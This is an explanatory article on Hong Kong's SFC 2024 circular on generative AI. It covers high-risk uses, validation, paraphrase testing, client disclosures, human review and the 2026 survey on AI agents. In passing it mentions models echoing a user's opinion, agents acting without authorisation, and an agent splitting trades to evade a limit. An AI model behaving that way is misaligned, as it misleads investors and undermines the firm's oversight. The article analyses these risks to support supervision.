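# Hong Kong's SFC Circular on Generative AI: High-Risk Uses and the Duty to Notify

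## The 2024 circular and what it counts as high-risk

The Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) regulates Hong Kong's securities and futures markets. Companies need an SFC licence to carry out "regulated activities" there, such as dealing in securities, advising on them or managing other people's investments. There were 3,470 of these licensed corporations at the end of March 2026, according to the SFC's *Year in Review* (2026). On 12 November 2024 the SFC sent licensed corporations a circular about generative AI language models, the systems behind modern chatbots. The SFC set out what it expects of any firm that uses such a model and asked for extra safeguards in "high-risk use cases", where the model gives investors recommendations, advice or research.

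Hong Kong's financial firms had taken up generative AI early. Two weeks before the circular, the city's Financial Services and the Treasury Bureau (財庫局) published a policy statement on responsible AI in finance, *有關在金融市場負責任地應用人工智能的政策宣言* (2024). It cites a 2023 survey by the software company Finastra, in which 38% of Hong Kong's financial institutions used generative AI, compared with 26% worldwide. The SFC had meanwhile talked to a cross-section of local and international firms, and found that firms were using AI language models to answer clients through public chatbots, summarise information, write research reports, pick out investment signals and write computer code. The circular lists these uses in its main text, which the compliance consultancy ComplianceDirect (2024) reprinted in a client newsletter.

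The SFC was partly worried that firms with no AI expertise might start using language models before they had any controls. Financial firms had used older kinds of AI for decades, but those took technical skill, whereas anyone who can type a question can use a language model. The SFC also feared that human-sounding answers would gain too much trust, "with users accepting their outputs without critical evaluation".

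Those answers can be wrong in several ways. A model can hallucinate, which for the SFC means "providing plausible responses to enquiries which are in fact wrong". The SFC includes models' tendency to echo the user's opinion, correct or not, under the same heading. An investor who suggests that a falling share is a bargain may therefore get back a fluent case for buying it. Bias can enter through the training data or the developer's design choices. Performance can drift, until a model that worked at launch no longer does what its designers intended. The SFC also pointed to risks beyond the output itself: cyberattacks, leaks of confidential data and dependence on a small number of outside suppliers.

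The circular applies to licensed corporations that offer services or functions provided by an AI language model in relation to their regulated activities, whether the model comes from the firm, another company in its group, an outside vendor or an open-source project. It covers more than investment advice, including, for instance, a broker's customer-service chatbot, although the law firm Freshfields describes it as a circular on AI in investment advisory services.

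Most of the circular's detail falls under four core principles. Senior management should ensure that effective policies and qualified people govern a model from design to retirement. Under AI model risk management, a firm should test a model before approving it, monitor it afterwards and, where practicable, keep the people who build it separate from those who check it. Cybersecurity and data risk management covers attacks on the model, leaks of confidential information and the quality of training data. Under third-party provider risk management, a firm should choose suppliers carefully, continue to monitor them and plan for service failures.

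### Legal force and enforcement

Clifford Chance's *SFC's Circular to licensed corporations* (2024) treats the circular, which is not legislation, as guidance on how firms can meet regulatory obligations when using these models. The SFC uses both advisory and mandatory language. Its annual report chapter *Leading financial market transformation through technology and ESG* (2025) refers to "regulatory expectations" and, in the next sentence, to "requirements". In the circular, the SFC almost always writes "should" but also tells firms to ensure "full compliance". The circular took effect immediately, with no transition period. The SFC promised "a pragmatic approach" in judging firms that need time to update their policies, but it did not say when this leniency would end.

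The SFC would most likely treat a breach of the AI circular as a breach of older, more general duties. On 25 November 2024 it issued another circular, on ratings of companies' environmental and social record, which cites General Principles 2 and 3 of the SFC's Code of Conduct. Under these principles, asset managers should use "due skill, care and diligence" when they hire outside providers and have adequate resources to conduct their business properly. The AI circular uses nearly the same two phrases without citing the Code. So a firm that put an untested model in front of clients would probably face a charge of poor diligence or weak internal controls, with the circular as evidence of what the SFC had told it to do. I infer this from the shared wording, since the circular's main text has no clause on penalties. A breach could also put the firm's licence at risk, because the SFC (2025) allows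 only "fit and proper" persons to hold one, and in the AI circular it expects fit and proper staff to oversee the models.

The SFC does punish failures in product checks and research, two areas where an AI language model might go wrong. In the year to 31 March 2026, it fined 13 firms a total of about HK$84.5 million. It fined EFG Bank HK$10.85 million for failures that included missing due-diligence records for 141 bonds, and HSBC HK$4.2 million for missing or incorrect disclosures about its investment banking ties to companies covered in more than 4,200 research reports. But none of the disciplinary cases in the SFC's account of that year concerns a firm's use of AI. The SFC also noted 1,856 breaches from 212 on-site inspections, and its account does not attribute any of them to the circular.

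The absence shows little, because disciplinary cases are slow. One of that year's fines, on Freeman Commodities, was for conduct in 2017 and 2018. A different circular, of 9 October 2024, dealt with failings in the management of private funds and client portfolios, and by March 2026 the SFC had taken about five disciplinary actions over such failings, according to Conventus Law (2026). Conventus Law also reports that licensed corporations must disclose their use of generative AI in an annual questionnaire, so the SFC can readily identify which firms to question. The SFC also still uses the generative AI circular. In its 2026 circular on AI-enabled cyberattacks, it told firms to take the four core principles into account, according to Charltons' *New SFC Requirements for Cybersecurity to Counter AI-enabled Cyber Threats*.

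### How a use comes to be high-risk

The high-risk label applies to a use, so the same model can be high-risk in one job and not in another. Among senior management's responsibilities, the SFC includes a general test under which a firm's governance framework should identify high-risk uses by considering "any potential adverse client impact", particularly if the output is inaccurate or inappropriate. In practice, someone at the firm has to assume the model is wrong and work out how that would affect the client. The SFC sets no threshold for the amount of money, number of clients or probability involved. Read literally, "any" would cover almost every use that affects a client. Proportionality has to come from another part of the circular, which lets firms fit their measures to "the materiality of the impact and the level of risk".

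The SFC generally regards a model as high-risk when a firm uses it for "providing investment recommendations, investment advice or investment research to investors or clients". Its reason is that bad output may lead the firm to recommend unsuitable products or may misinform investors who are making their own decisions. For example, an adviser who relies on a faulty AI analysis might steer a retired client into a volatile fund. An AI-written research note with an invented profit figure could mislead a day trader even if no adviser is involved.

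"Generally speaking" leaves room for both exceptions and additions to the list. Clifford Chance renders it as "prima facie" high-risk, which suggests a presumption that a firm could try to rebut for, say, a harmless kind of research. The SFC gives no example of a successful rebuttal, and a cautious firm would not count on one. Uses beyond the three listed can also be high-risk. The SFC does not say so outright, but the general test implies it, because the SFC would have had no reason to ask management to look for other high-risk uses if only those three could qualify.

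For high-risk uses, the SFC expects firms to check accuracy more closely, test with reworded prompts, have a person review the output and make repeated disclosures to clients. It also reminds firms of their duty to notify it of significant business changes.

### Four borderline cases

A broker's chatbot that answers questions about a client's account, such as the cash balance or the settlement date of a sale, gives neither advice nor research, so it falls outside the three named uses. The firm should still tell users prominently that they are dealing with AI and that its answers may be inaccurate, because the chatbot is part of the client interface. The firm also has to judge whether the chatbot is high-risk under the general test. A wrong answer about how to change an address wastes a few minutes, but a client given the wrong deadline for a margin call (a demand for more collateral behind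 a position bought with borrowed money) could lose the position. The general test therefore probably makes only a few account questions high-risk.

Now suppose a client asks the same chatbot where to put some spare cash, and it names a fund. This is almost certainly an investment recommendation to a client, and therefore high-risk. Naming a fund isn't enough to make an answer a recommendation, though, because the chatbot would also have to name the fund to tell a client who already owns it what it charges. The circular's main text doesn't define "recommendation", so firms have to decide when stating a fact about a product becomes steering somebody towards it, presumably much as they do for human staff.

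A chatbot with an open text box can become a high-risk use whenever a client asks it an investment question. The firm could treat the whole chatbot as high-risk, or it could add a filter that blocks investment answers. However, the SFC counts content filtering as model development, so a firm that adds a filter takes on requirements that do not apply to a firm using an off-the-shelf product with only its basic settings changed. A filter that let some investment answers through would be worse, because the firm would then be giving recommendations without the safeguards meant for them.

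In the third case, a firm's model summarises analysts' reports for the firm's own staff. The circular probably covers this, even though its wording refers to firms "offering services or functionality". The SFC had internal uses in mind when it listed what firms were doing, and the circular also warns about staff who use AI browser extensions. But as worded, the three named uses don't include staff summaries, because nothing goes to investors or clients.

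The SFC's reason for the high-risk label could also apply to internal use. One of its two concerns is that bad output leads a firm to recommend unsuitable products, and a firm makes recommendations through its staff. An adviser might recommend a bond after reading a summary that left out a warning about its redemption terms. DigiconAsia cites document summaries as a case where the line between internal and client-facing use may be unclear. Much probably depends on how staff use the summary. If they check the original report before advising anyone, the risk to clients is small. If they paste the summary into a client note with light edits, the firm is arguably using the model to provide research to clients. The SFC does not specify how much work staff must do between the model's output and what the client receives.

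The last case is a model that scans news and company filings and flags shares for a fund manager. The SFC knew about this use, since it lists investment signals among existing uses, but it did not name them as high-risk. The fund's clients receive no recommendation from the model, but they bear the losses if the manager trades on a false signal, and the general test covers harm to clients by any route. This suggests that signal-finding can still become high-risk as the manager relies on it more heavily, for example when a signal sets off a trade instead of being one input among twenty. The question affects most of the industry, as 2,407 firms held an asset management licence in March 2026.

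More recent remarks from the SFC support the stricter reading. On 2 November 2026 its chief executive, Julia Leung, spoke at Hong Kong FinTech Week about AI agents, systems that choose and carry out steps towards a goal with limited human instruction. She wanted stricter, risk-based safeguards for agents that advise clients, make portfolio decisions or execute trades, as 金融界's *梁凤仪：香港金融中介机构应用AI规模及速度日渐提升* (2026) reported. Her remarks grouped portfolio decisions with client advice, which the 2024 list does not. The SFC said the same day that controls should match an application's authority and potential impact, according to 智通财经's *香港证监会：人工智能应用日益普及 负责任的规模化发展仍具挑战* (2026). By that standard, a model that only flags shares for a human manager has little authority. Leung was also speaking specifically about agents, and her speech does not amend the circular.

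### Who answers for the output

The SFC holds firms accountable for their model's output in every class of use, regardless of the safeguards they have adopted. A firm therefore cannot defend itself by saying that it tested the model thoroughly or that the vendor promised the model would not hallucinate. If the model is open source and has no identifiable supplier to investigate, the firm still has to meet the other applicable requirements.

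Many licensed corporations, however, are local arms of much larger businesses. Foreign financial groups controlled about 14% of them in March 2026, and those firms employed about 34% of all licensed individuals. The 20 large institutions that the SFC surveyed in July and August 2026 together had 78 affiliated licensed corporations in Hong Kong. In such a group, one team in London or New York may well test models for the whole group. The SFC allows a licensed corporation to delegate functions such as model validation to a group company, but the corporation remains responsible for its own compliance.

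If the delegated work relates to a high-risk use, the licensed corporation should also have "sufficient management oversight and ongoing monitoring" of its own deployment of the model. For example, if the New York team validated a research-writing model on American shares and English prompts, its results are weak evidence of how well the model will work when the Hong Kong firm uses it to write in Chinese about small local companies. Somebody in Hong Kong with authority has to monitor how the model performs there and, presumably, be able to stop its use. The SFC does not specify how often that person should check the model or whether they must see the group's test results, though oversight hardly seems sufficient without those results.

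## Accuracy checks, prompt testing and disclosure to clients

### Checking accuracy

Model validation applies to every AI language model in scope, high-risk or not. A firm should validate a model before approving it, and again after any material change to its design, assumptions, inputs, calculations or outputs. Validation should also cover the cybersecurity and data controls around the model, and the firm should document the results, according to Debevoise's *Helpful Guidance on Managing (Non-Cybersecurity) AI Risks from Hong Kong’s SFC* (2024). Replacing the underlying model with a newer version would almost certainly be a material change. Adding a batch of fund documents for a chatbot to search might also be one, since it changes the model's inputs.

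Firms should also test the whole system end to end, from the user's question to the answer on the screen. In a broker's chatbot, a question may pass through a content filter, a template that adds instructions and a search that fetches passages from the firm's documents before the language model answers. A good model will still quote the wrong fee if the search returns last year's fee sheet. Such set-ups are now normal at big firms. 证券时报's *首份AI应用调查，香港证监会划四大监管重点，AI不能替人背锅* (2026) reported that 90% of the 20 large institutions in the SFC's 2026 survey had connected AI tools to internal systems.

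The data a model is given can matter more than the model. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of three models on 14 questions about Indian mutual funds, each worded three ways. The models got 7 of 126 answers wrong when a lookup tool returned clearly labelled figures, and 96 wrong when it returned a single, vaguely labelled figure that was not the one the question called for. For example, when asked for the month's net inflow into equity funds, GPT-4.1 reported a figure labelled "growth", which was actually the change in the funds' assets and about three times the true inflow. Of five further models, four got at least 99 of 126 wrong, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol got 38 wrong and mostly flagged the problem or asked a question back. The researchers deliberately chose awkward data, so these counts show how errors arise, not how often a client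 would encounter one.

For high-risk uses, validation and monitoring should improve factual accuracy "to a level commensurate with the specific use case", in Debevoise's summary. The SFC does not put a number on that level, so a firm has to set its own standard and be ready to defend it. It could reasonably be stricter about a fund's fees or a redemption deadline, where one wrong figure costs a client money, than about a general description of the bond market. A single pass mark might not have helped much, because a firm could meet almost any threshold by choosing an easy test. The three models in the Indian study had an error rate of about 6% or 76% on the same questions, depending on the data they received.

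Some vendors market products as eliminating hallucination. The SFC warns that these products have limitations and tells firms to assess how reliable they are. Yadav and colleagues show how one obvious technique, checking every figure in an answer against the source data, can miss errors. One fund had returned 14.72% a year over three years to investors who bought it directly, and 13.97% to those who bought through a distributor and paid its commission. Both figures match the data, but a client who bought through a distributor and is told 14.72% has the wrong answer. The same problem can arise with Hong Kong funds, many of which have share classes with different fees.

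The researchers also used GPT-6.1 Sol as an automatic checker. Given the data, it caught 23 of 44 mislabelled figures in the answers. Given a description of each data field as well, it caught 40. But it then rejected 17 of 61 acceptable answers, and it passed 42 of 52 answers that had picked one meaning of a vague question without saying so.

After launch, a firm should keep checking that the model is fit for its purpose, particularly after markets or the economy shift, or after the firm trains the model further on a new dataset. An unchanged model can also go out of date. In the Indian study, GPT-4.1 calculated capital gains tax under a rule that the government had replaced in July 2024, and got the tax right only when the researchers put the current rule in the prompt.

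In high-risk uses, the testing and monitoring should continue even if a person reviews the output, because new risks may emerge. A reviewer who sees one answer at a time could also easily miss a slow rise in the error rate, which shows up only when someone counts the errors.

### Customised, configured and supplied models

A firm's duties also depend on what it does to the model. The SFC divides a model's life into development, which covers design, customisation, testing and calibration, and management, which covers validation, approval, monitoring, use and retirement. A firm takes on both sets of duties if it customises a model, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on the firm's own examples) or connecting it to a document search (retrieval-augmented generation). Where practicable, the people who customise the model should not also validate and approve it. A brokerage with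 two technologists may struggle to separate these roles, but the SFC lets firms take the use and its level of risk into account.

According to Clifford Chance, a firm that only configures the essential parameters of an off-the-shelf product must meet the management duties but not the development ones. Freshfields, however, links validation to firms that develop or customise a model, as does Linklaters' *Key implications of Hong Kong’s new SFC circular on GenAI Language Models*. Clifford Chance's reading seems better, because the SFC puts validation among the management stages. End-to-end testing is less clear, since "testing" appears among the development stages. A firm that merely switched on a vendor's chatbot could argue that the vendor should do the testing. I doubt this argument would succeed for a high-risk use, because it is hard to see how a firm could validate a chatbot without putting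 questions to it and reading the answers.

Many firms will rely on a supplier that reveals little about its training data or tests. In that case, the SFC expects the firm to assess, as far as practicable, whether the supplier has an effective framework for managing model risk. The firm should also assess whether the model's output and performance suit its own uses. The first assessment depends on what the supplier will disclose, but the firm can test the output itself with its own clients' questions. Those tests will probably provide most of the useful evidence about an opaque model.

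Linklaters expects licensed corporations to use contracts to pass some of their obligations on to technology suppliers, even though the SFC does not license those suppliers. A clause requiring suppliers to give notice before they update the model would be especially useful, because a firm cannot revalidate the model after a change it doesn't know about. A&O Shearman's *Hong Kong SFC issues circular on the use of generative AI* notes that the SFC gave examples of the checks it expects on suppliers, but firms may still need further clarification.

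### Rewording the question

The SFC expects firms to test prompts in high-risk uses because models reportedly give different predictions for inputs with the same meaning. It does not set a separate test with reworded prompts for other uses, although a thorough end-to-end test would probably include some.

A language model uses the exact text it is given to calculate how likely each possible next word is, then picks one and repeats the process. Two questions with the same meaning but different wording therefore produce different probabilities, and one changed word early in an answer can lead to a different conclusion. If the system searches documents, rewording the question may also retrieve different passages. Even giving the model the same passages does not guarantee consistent answers to paraphrased questions, according to *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group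 Relative Policy Optimization* (2025).

A firm that tests a prompt only by swapping in synonyms could underestimate how much its results depend on wording. In a text-labelling task, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that restructuring the clauses of a prompt about investors moved the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings, while synonyms made little difference. Having the model reason longer may not solve the problem. For recommendations of commercial brands, *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) found that rewording a prompt changed the results more than rerunning it did, and that extra reasoning effort did not close the gap.

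This invented example shows how a test might work. A broker takes 200 questions like those clients ask its investment chatbot and words each one in five ways, which produces 1,000 answers. Before reading the answers, it decides that they match if the chatbot names the same fund or declines to name one, and any suggested percentage in shares stays within five points. All five answers match for 164 questions, or 82%. Of the 36 questions that fail, 24 have one answer that differs from the other four, and 12 split three to two.

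The broker could also truthfully report that 952 of the 1,000 answers, or 95%, match the most common answer to their question. The SFC does not specify a measure, so a firm should say which one it used. The 82% comes from the stricter measure and, with only 200 questions, has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

Some of the failures may come from randomness in the model's output rather than from the wording, because the same prompt can produce different advice on different runs. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) ran identical prompts through a two-step system five times and found that most of the variation arose when the model wrote new advice, rather than when a second step turned that advice into numbers. Our broker should therefore also ask each question five times in identical words. If 188 of the 200 questions get consistent answers, about 12 of the 36 failures would probably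 have happened without any rewording.

The broker then looks for the causes. Suppose that in 21 of the failures, rewording the question led the search to a different document, and that the other 15 questions were vague, such as "is this fund safe?" The broker can fix the search, and the chatbot should respond to vague questions by asking what the client means. If answers about a complex product still vary, the broker could block them and send the client to a human adviser. The broker should then retest with new wordings, because a fix that works on the old ones may not work on others.

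The consistency score takes little work to produce because nobody needs to know the right answers. *What Did I Do Wrong?* makes the same point about "sensitivity", a similar measure that tracks how a model's classifications change when the prompt is rephrased. However, the consistency score doesn't measure accuracy, so a chatbot that recommends the same unsuitable fund five times would get a perfect score.

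Clients also vary in ways a rewording test would miss. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) asked seven current models what share of financial assets each of 800 real American households should hold in stocks. Repeating the same prompt moved the recommendation by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers then changed only the household's stated willingness to take risk, using the answers the same person gave to a survey in 2007 and 2009. The recommendation moved by 10 to 16 points on average, and by 24 to 35 points where the person's answer had changed.

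People often change that answer. In the full survey panel, 41% chose a different one the second time. Some will have changed their view of risk, especially after the 2008 financial crisis, but others probably just ticked a neighbouring box. The SFC's test concerns inputs with the same meaning, so a model could pass it and still be this sensitive to a single tick. *One Size Fits None* (2026) also found that stated risk tolerance dominated models' allocations, and that the models did not properly account for age, income, investment timeline and the need for ready cash.

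Bakshi and colleagues tried three rewritten prompts, one in the client's voice, on 100 of the households. The average swing between the two risk answers changed by no more than 2.5 points. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because the researchers compared the size of the swing under each wording, not the advice itself. A wording that added ten points to every recommendation would have left the swing unchanged.

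Asking a clarifying question worked better. When scripted clients had picked the wrong statement and said so when asked, the average swing fell from 33.5 points to 1.9. Real clients will be less clear than scripted ones. Simply warning the model that risk answers are unreliable had the unwanted effect of raising the average recommended stock allocation from 4% to 22% for clients who refused all financial risk. The main audit and its checks took 47,264 requests and cost about $98 in fees, so even a small firm could afford a test of this size.

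### Telling clients that they are dealing with AI

Every client-facing model needs a prominent notice that it is AI and may be wrong. In high-risk uses, the client should get both messages at every interaction, so one sentence in the account-opening documents is not enough.

It is less clear what counts as one interaction. If a client asks a chatbot twenty questions in a sitting, "every time" could mean once per sitting or once per answer. A cautious firm could cover both with a notice at the start of each session and a short label on each recommendation. The duty also depends on the client using the model directly, so as worded it doesn't seem to cover an AI-drafted research note that an adviser emails to a client.

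Recent evidence gives little reason to expect much from such notices. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) found that AI disclaimers did not substantially reduce people's trust in AI-generated information or their belief that it was correct. Average ratings of influence were similar for disclaimers on AI, financial and medical information (3.24, 3.27 and 3.23). Some participants took the warning as a sign of honesty, and one said it increased their confidence because it made the AI seem aware of its limitations. The results also suggested that people used to AI tools treat a repeated warning at the top of the page as background text. This is a problem for the SFC, because the high-risk label adds repetition. The study does not show that repeated notices are useless, though. They still reach clients who missed the first one, and they make it harder for a firm to pass its chatbot off as a person.

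The content of the notice may matter more than its frequency. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which drew on 1,448 conversations about 60 issues, found that chatbots persuaded people less when a notice disclosed that they were trying to persuade. With and without the notice, 95% to 96% of the chatbots' claims were accurate, so a drop in accuracy is unlikely to explain the result. The SFC's two messages cover what the client is talking to and whether it might be wrong, but not what the firm built it to achieve. A broker's chatbot could carry both messages without disclosing that it was built to steer clients towards the broker's own funds, although the SFC's other conduct rules may require the broker to disclose this.

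## Human review of AI output before it reaches the client

For high-risk uses, the SFC also expects a firm to have "a human in the loop to address hallucination risk". This person should review the model's output for factual accuracy before the firm relays it to the user, according to the circular's main text, as reprinted by ComplianceDirect. A cheaper check, such as having a compliance officer read chat logs the next day, may find errors, but it would not meet this expectation because clients would already have the answers.

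### What the reviewer checks

A recommendation can be factually accurate and still be unsuitable for the client. Suppose a model recommends a bond fund to a client who is saving for a deposit on a flat, and gives the fund's fee, yield and redemption terms correctly. A reviewer who checks only those facts could approve the recommendation even though the client needs the money in three months and the fund holds ten-year bonds. The risk of unsuitable recommendations is one of the SFC's reasons for the high-risk label, yet this safeguard does not require the reviewer to judge suitability. The firm is still responsible for the output, so a sensible reviewer would check both accuracy and suitability.

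The SFC does not specify the reviewer's job title. It expects the staff responsible for a firm's models to be competent in both AI and the business, and a reviewer would mostly need to know the business. A new graduate can spot a garbled sentence but may not notice that a research note gives a convertible bond's conversion price from before a share split. In the main text, the SFC also does not specify whether the reviewer needs an individual licence or whether the person who typed the question may approve the answer.

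The word "user" is also ambiguous. When an adviser asks a model to draft a recommendation, it makes more sense to treat the adviser as the reviewer, as long as no draft goes to the client unread. Read literally, "user" would mean the adviser, and a second person would have to check the draft before the adviser saw it, which the SFC is very unlikely to have meant. Treating the adviser as the reviewer also adds the least work, because a careful adviser would read the draft anyway.

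### The workload for a live chatbot

When a chatbot advises clients directly, the firm has to add a person to review its answers. If a hypothetical broker's chatbot gives 5,000 high-risk answers a day and each takes two minutes to review, the broker needs about 167 hours of review a day, or 24 reviewers working seven hours each. Two minutes is enough to check a fee against a fund document, but not to check a comparison of five funds. At ten minutes an answer, the broker would need about 119 reviewers.

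Clients would also have to wait. If 1,000 questions arrive in the first hour of trading, 20 reviewers can check only 600 of them in that hour. A client who asks at the end of the hour waits another 40 minutes, by which time the price may have moved and the answer may no longer be accurate.

The broker could cut the work by reviewing only investment answers. If those make up 400 of the 5,000, review takes about 13 hours a day, which two people can manage. But the broker then depends on software to sort the answers. If the software misses 5% of the investment answers, 20 a day go to clients without review.

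Reviewing a random sample would be even cheaper, but it would miss most errors. If 2% of the 5,000 answers are wrong, a reviewer who reads a 5% sample will find about five of the 100 errors. That helps estimate the error rate, but the other 95 wrong answers still reach clients. Alternatively, staff could approve a few hundred standard answers in advance and let the model only choose among them. A person would then have reviewed the wording of each answer, but nobody would have checked that it answered the particular client's question. It is debatable whether this would satisfy the SFC.

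Many firms would probably do better to have the chatbot draft an answer for a human adviser to edit and send. The client waits longer, but the firm needs no separate team of reviewers.

### How much flexibility the SFC allows

The circular's main text contains no exception specific to human review. It lets firms apply all the requirements "in a risk-based manner", but that is a weak basis for skipping human review, because the SFC asks for such review only where it considers the risk high.

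Law firms differ on whether the human review requirement allows further flexibility. Clifford Chance reports that the SFC notes there may be flexibility depending on the use case, and A&O Shearman reports that licensed corporations have some flexibility to comply case by case. Debevoise lists the requirement without any exception. The circular's main text doesn't mention this flexibility, so Clifford Chance and A&O Shearman presumably took it from a footnote or the appendix. Neither firm explains which uses would qualify for lighter review or whether a licensed corporation has to ask the SFC first.

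A&O Shearman gives communication surveillance, in which a firm scans its staff's messages for signs of misconduct, as an example of an activity where human review of every output may be impractical. Checking the model's result for every message would mean doing the work the firm bought the model to do. However, surveillance results go to the compliance team, so this isn't one of the three uses the SFC named as high-risk, and the example is little help to a broker who wants to run an advice chatbot.

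The broker could make a better argument from the disclosure safeguard. The SFC asks for a notice at every interaction, so it must have expected some clients to use high-risk models directly, and a chatbot can hardly hold a conversation if a reviewer has to check every reply first. The argument has limits, because clients can still interact with a slow system. A broker relying on it would want to limit the chatbot to a narrow range of products, measure its error rate and be able to switch it off quickly, and should raise the plan with the SFC early.

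### Whether reviewers catch the errors

Human review is worthwhile only if reviewers notice mistakes. A reviewer reads the same fluent text as the client and may trust it just as readily. The work is also monotonous. If 2% of answers are wrong and each answer takes two minutes to review, a reviewer sees one wrong answer every 100 minutes on average, and after a long run of good answers has good reason to expect another.

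At this scale, a small drop in reviewers' attention can let many more wrong answers reach clients. If the invented broker's reviewers catch 80% of the 100 wrong answers each day, 20 reach clients. If they catch half, 50 do. Clients may trust these answers more if they know a person has approved them.

Reviewers also need a screen that shows the client's question and the source passages next to the answer, with definitions of any figures. The automatic checker in the Indian fund study caught far more mislabelled figures once it had a description of each data field, and a person without those descriptions could also match a return to the wrong share class.

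A firm can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known errors in the AI output they check. If they catch 80 of 100, their true catch rate is probably within about eight percentage points of 80%. The SFC does not ask for such a test, but without one a firm knows only that someone approved the output, not how often reviewers miss errors.

Executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, consider human oversight of individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*. They want firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the entire process, as firms would have done before using AI. This addresses a weakness of output review, since a reviewer who sees one answer at a time can't fix a bad document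 search that causes hundreds of errors. But it doesn't help a client who gets a wrong answer before the process is fixed. The SFC's 2024 approach covers both problems by combining review with continued testing and monitoring.

### What the Monetary Authority expects of banks

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, published guidance on customer-facing generative AI on 19 August 2024, about three months before the SFC's circular. The guidance extended a 2019 consumer protection framework that covered big data and older AI.

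Two summaries of the HKMA's guidance differ on when a bank needs human review. Timothy Loh LLP's *HKMA Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists human-in-the-loop oversight "for early-stage customer-facing use", which suggests a bank could relax the oversight once its chatbot had a good record. Mondaq's *HKMA enhanced consumer protection in the use of GenAI* connects the early stage with validation of the model and gives no end date for human involvement. Timothy Loh LLP used an AI tool to write its summary, so a bank should check the HKMA's own wording before it plans to end human review.

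On either account, the HKMA's expectation covers more uses than the SFC's but is less strict. It applies to customer-facing generative AI in general, including a chatbot that explains credit card fees, whereas the SFC asks for human review only in high-risk uses. Mondaq describes the HKMA's expectation as a person "retaining control in the decision-making process" to ensure accurate output, which a bank might plausibly do by setting limits on the chatbot and taking over difficult conversations. The SFC's wording calls for a person to check the output before it is sent.

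The HKMA also wants banks to offer customers a way to opt out, according to Timothy Loh LLP. The main text of the SFC circular has no equivalent, so a banking group that also owns a licensed corporation may have to run similar chatbots under different rules. The simplest solution would be to adopt the stricter rule on each point.

*Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI* (Lai, 2026) reports that the industry welcomed the HKMA's latest paper on the subject, but that smaller banks could find model governance difficult.

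### AI agents and the 2026 survey

The 2024 safeguard suits a model that takes a question and returns an answer, but an agent does more in between. An agent asked to move a tenth of a client's portfolio from shares into bonds might look up the holdings, fetch prices, read several fund documents, choose a fund, calculate the trades and, if the firm allows it, place the orders.

Linklaters reports that in 2024 the SFC cautioned firms against relying too heavily on language models in agentic workflows, where it is typically difficult to build in enough human supervision. By late 2026, many large firms were using or testing agents anyway, and the SFC had begun to plan for other forms of control.

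On 2 November 2026 the SFC published the results of its summer survey of 20 large institutions, its first on how such firms use AI. 智通财经 reported that 30% of respondents were already using agents in their business and another 25% were piloting them. If the percentages refer to the 20 institutions, six were using agents and five were piloting them. Nineteen of the 20 expected to speed up their use of AI over the following year.

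The institutions used agents mainly to find information, draft content, develop software, run operational workflows and support some trading-related activities. Client advice was not among the main uses. The agents varied in autonomy and human involvement, so the 30% may include tools that wait for approval at every stage. The survey is weak evidence about small brokers, which have fewer technologists and probably fewer agents.

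As their AI applications multiplied, the institutions found it harder to extend their controls, keep responsibilities clear and maintain human oversight. One of the four priorities the SFC drew from the survey is to re-examine how human accountability and oversight should work as workflows become more autonomous. Eric Yip, its executive director for intermediaries, also asked how investor protection should evolve when firms use AI in sales, account opening and advice, according to Now財經台's *【證監調查】30%機構已用代理型AI 95%料未來1年加快應用*.

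金融界 reported that Julia Leung, in her FinTech Week speech on the day of the survey, called human review of every intermediate step impractical. For example, if an agent took 20 steps to handle each of the invented broker's 5,000 daily requests, and a reviewer spent only 30 seconds on each step, the review would take 833 hours a day.

Leung warned that agents can accumulate and amplify errors over several steps, act without authorisation and unintentionally disrupt other institutions. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors are independent and uncorrected, its chance of getting 20 steps in a row right is about 82% (0.99^20). Nearly one 20-step request in five would contain an error, and a reviewer who saw only the final answer might have no way to find it.

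Leung suggested that firms first give agents more freedom in low-impact, reversible work, such as back-office processes and monitoring, and keep the stricter safeguards for advice, portfolio decisions and trading. For more autonomous agents, the SFC plans principles-based guidance under which people remain accountable and oversee the whole workflow.

The SFC's announcement of the survey was clearer about what might replace step-by-step review. It wants firms to set clear objectives, define which data an agent may access and which actions it may take, and have effective ways to monitor it and intervene. If controls match an application's authority and impact, the SFC would not require a person to approve every output or action.

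A firm might, for example, let an agent that rebalances portfolios trade up to HK$50,000 a day for each client, only in funds the client has already accepted, and require a person to approve anything larger. If the agent proposes 5,000 trades a day and 3% exceed the limit, staff have 150 to review, which takes five hours at two minutes each. The limit should apply to the day's total, because the agent could otherwise split a large trade into several small ones, even if nobody intended it to.

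### Whether the SFC has loosened its expectation

The 2024 safeguard concerns the output that a firm relays to the user, so it is consistent with Leung's remark about intermediate steps. If an agent takes 20 steps to draft a recommendation, the firm meets the circular's requirement when an adviser checks the draft before sending it, even if nobody reviews the steps.

The SFC's statement that it does not require approval of every output also covers the final answer to a client, since that is an output too. Read on its own, the statement could allow an advice chatbot to answer clients live, with monitoring and limits instead of a human reviewer. This would considerably loosen the 2024 expectation.

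There are good reasons not to read it that way yet. The SFC was discussing AI applications in general, and it never expected human review for most of them. The statement that people need not check everything is consistent with requiring a person to check investment advice. Leung also put advice among the uses that need stricter safeguards, and the SFC reminded firms in the same announcement to follow the existing rules. Three days earlier, according to 证券时报, SFC chairman Kelvin Wong had said that firms must keep "real and effective" human oversight of major decisions that affect clients' interests or involve investments.

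Wong's words may still allow some chatbot answers to go out unreviewed, since a single answer may not be a major decision and oversight need not mean reading every answer. Leung did not say that her stricter safeguards would include review before delivery. The SFC seems to be moving away from requiring human approval in every case, most clearly for agents, but a firm that stopped reviewing investment advice now would be relying on a general statement despite a specific expectation to the contrary.

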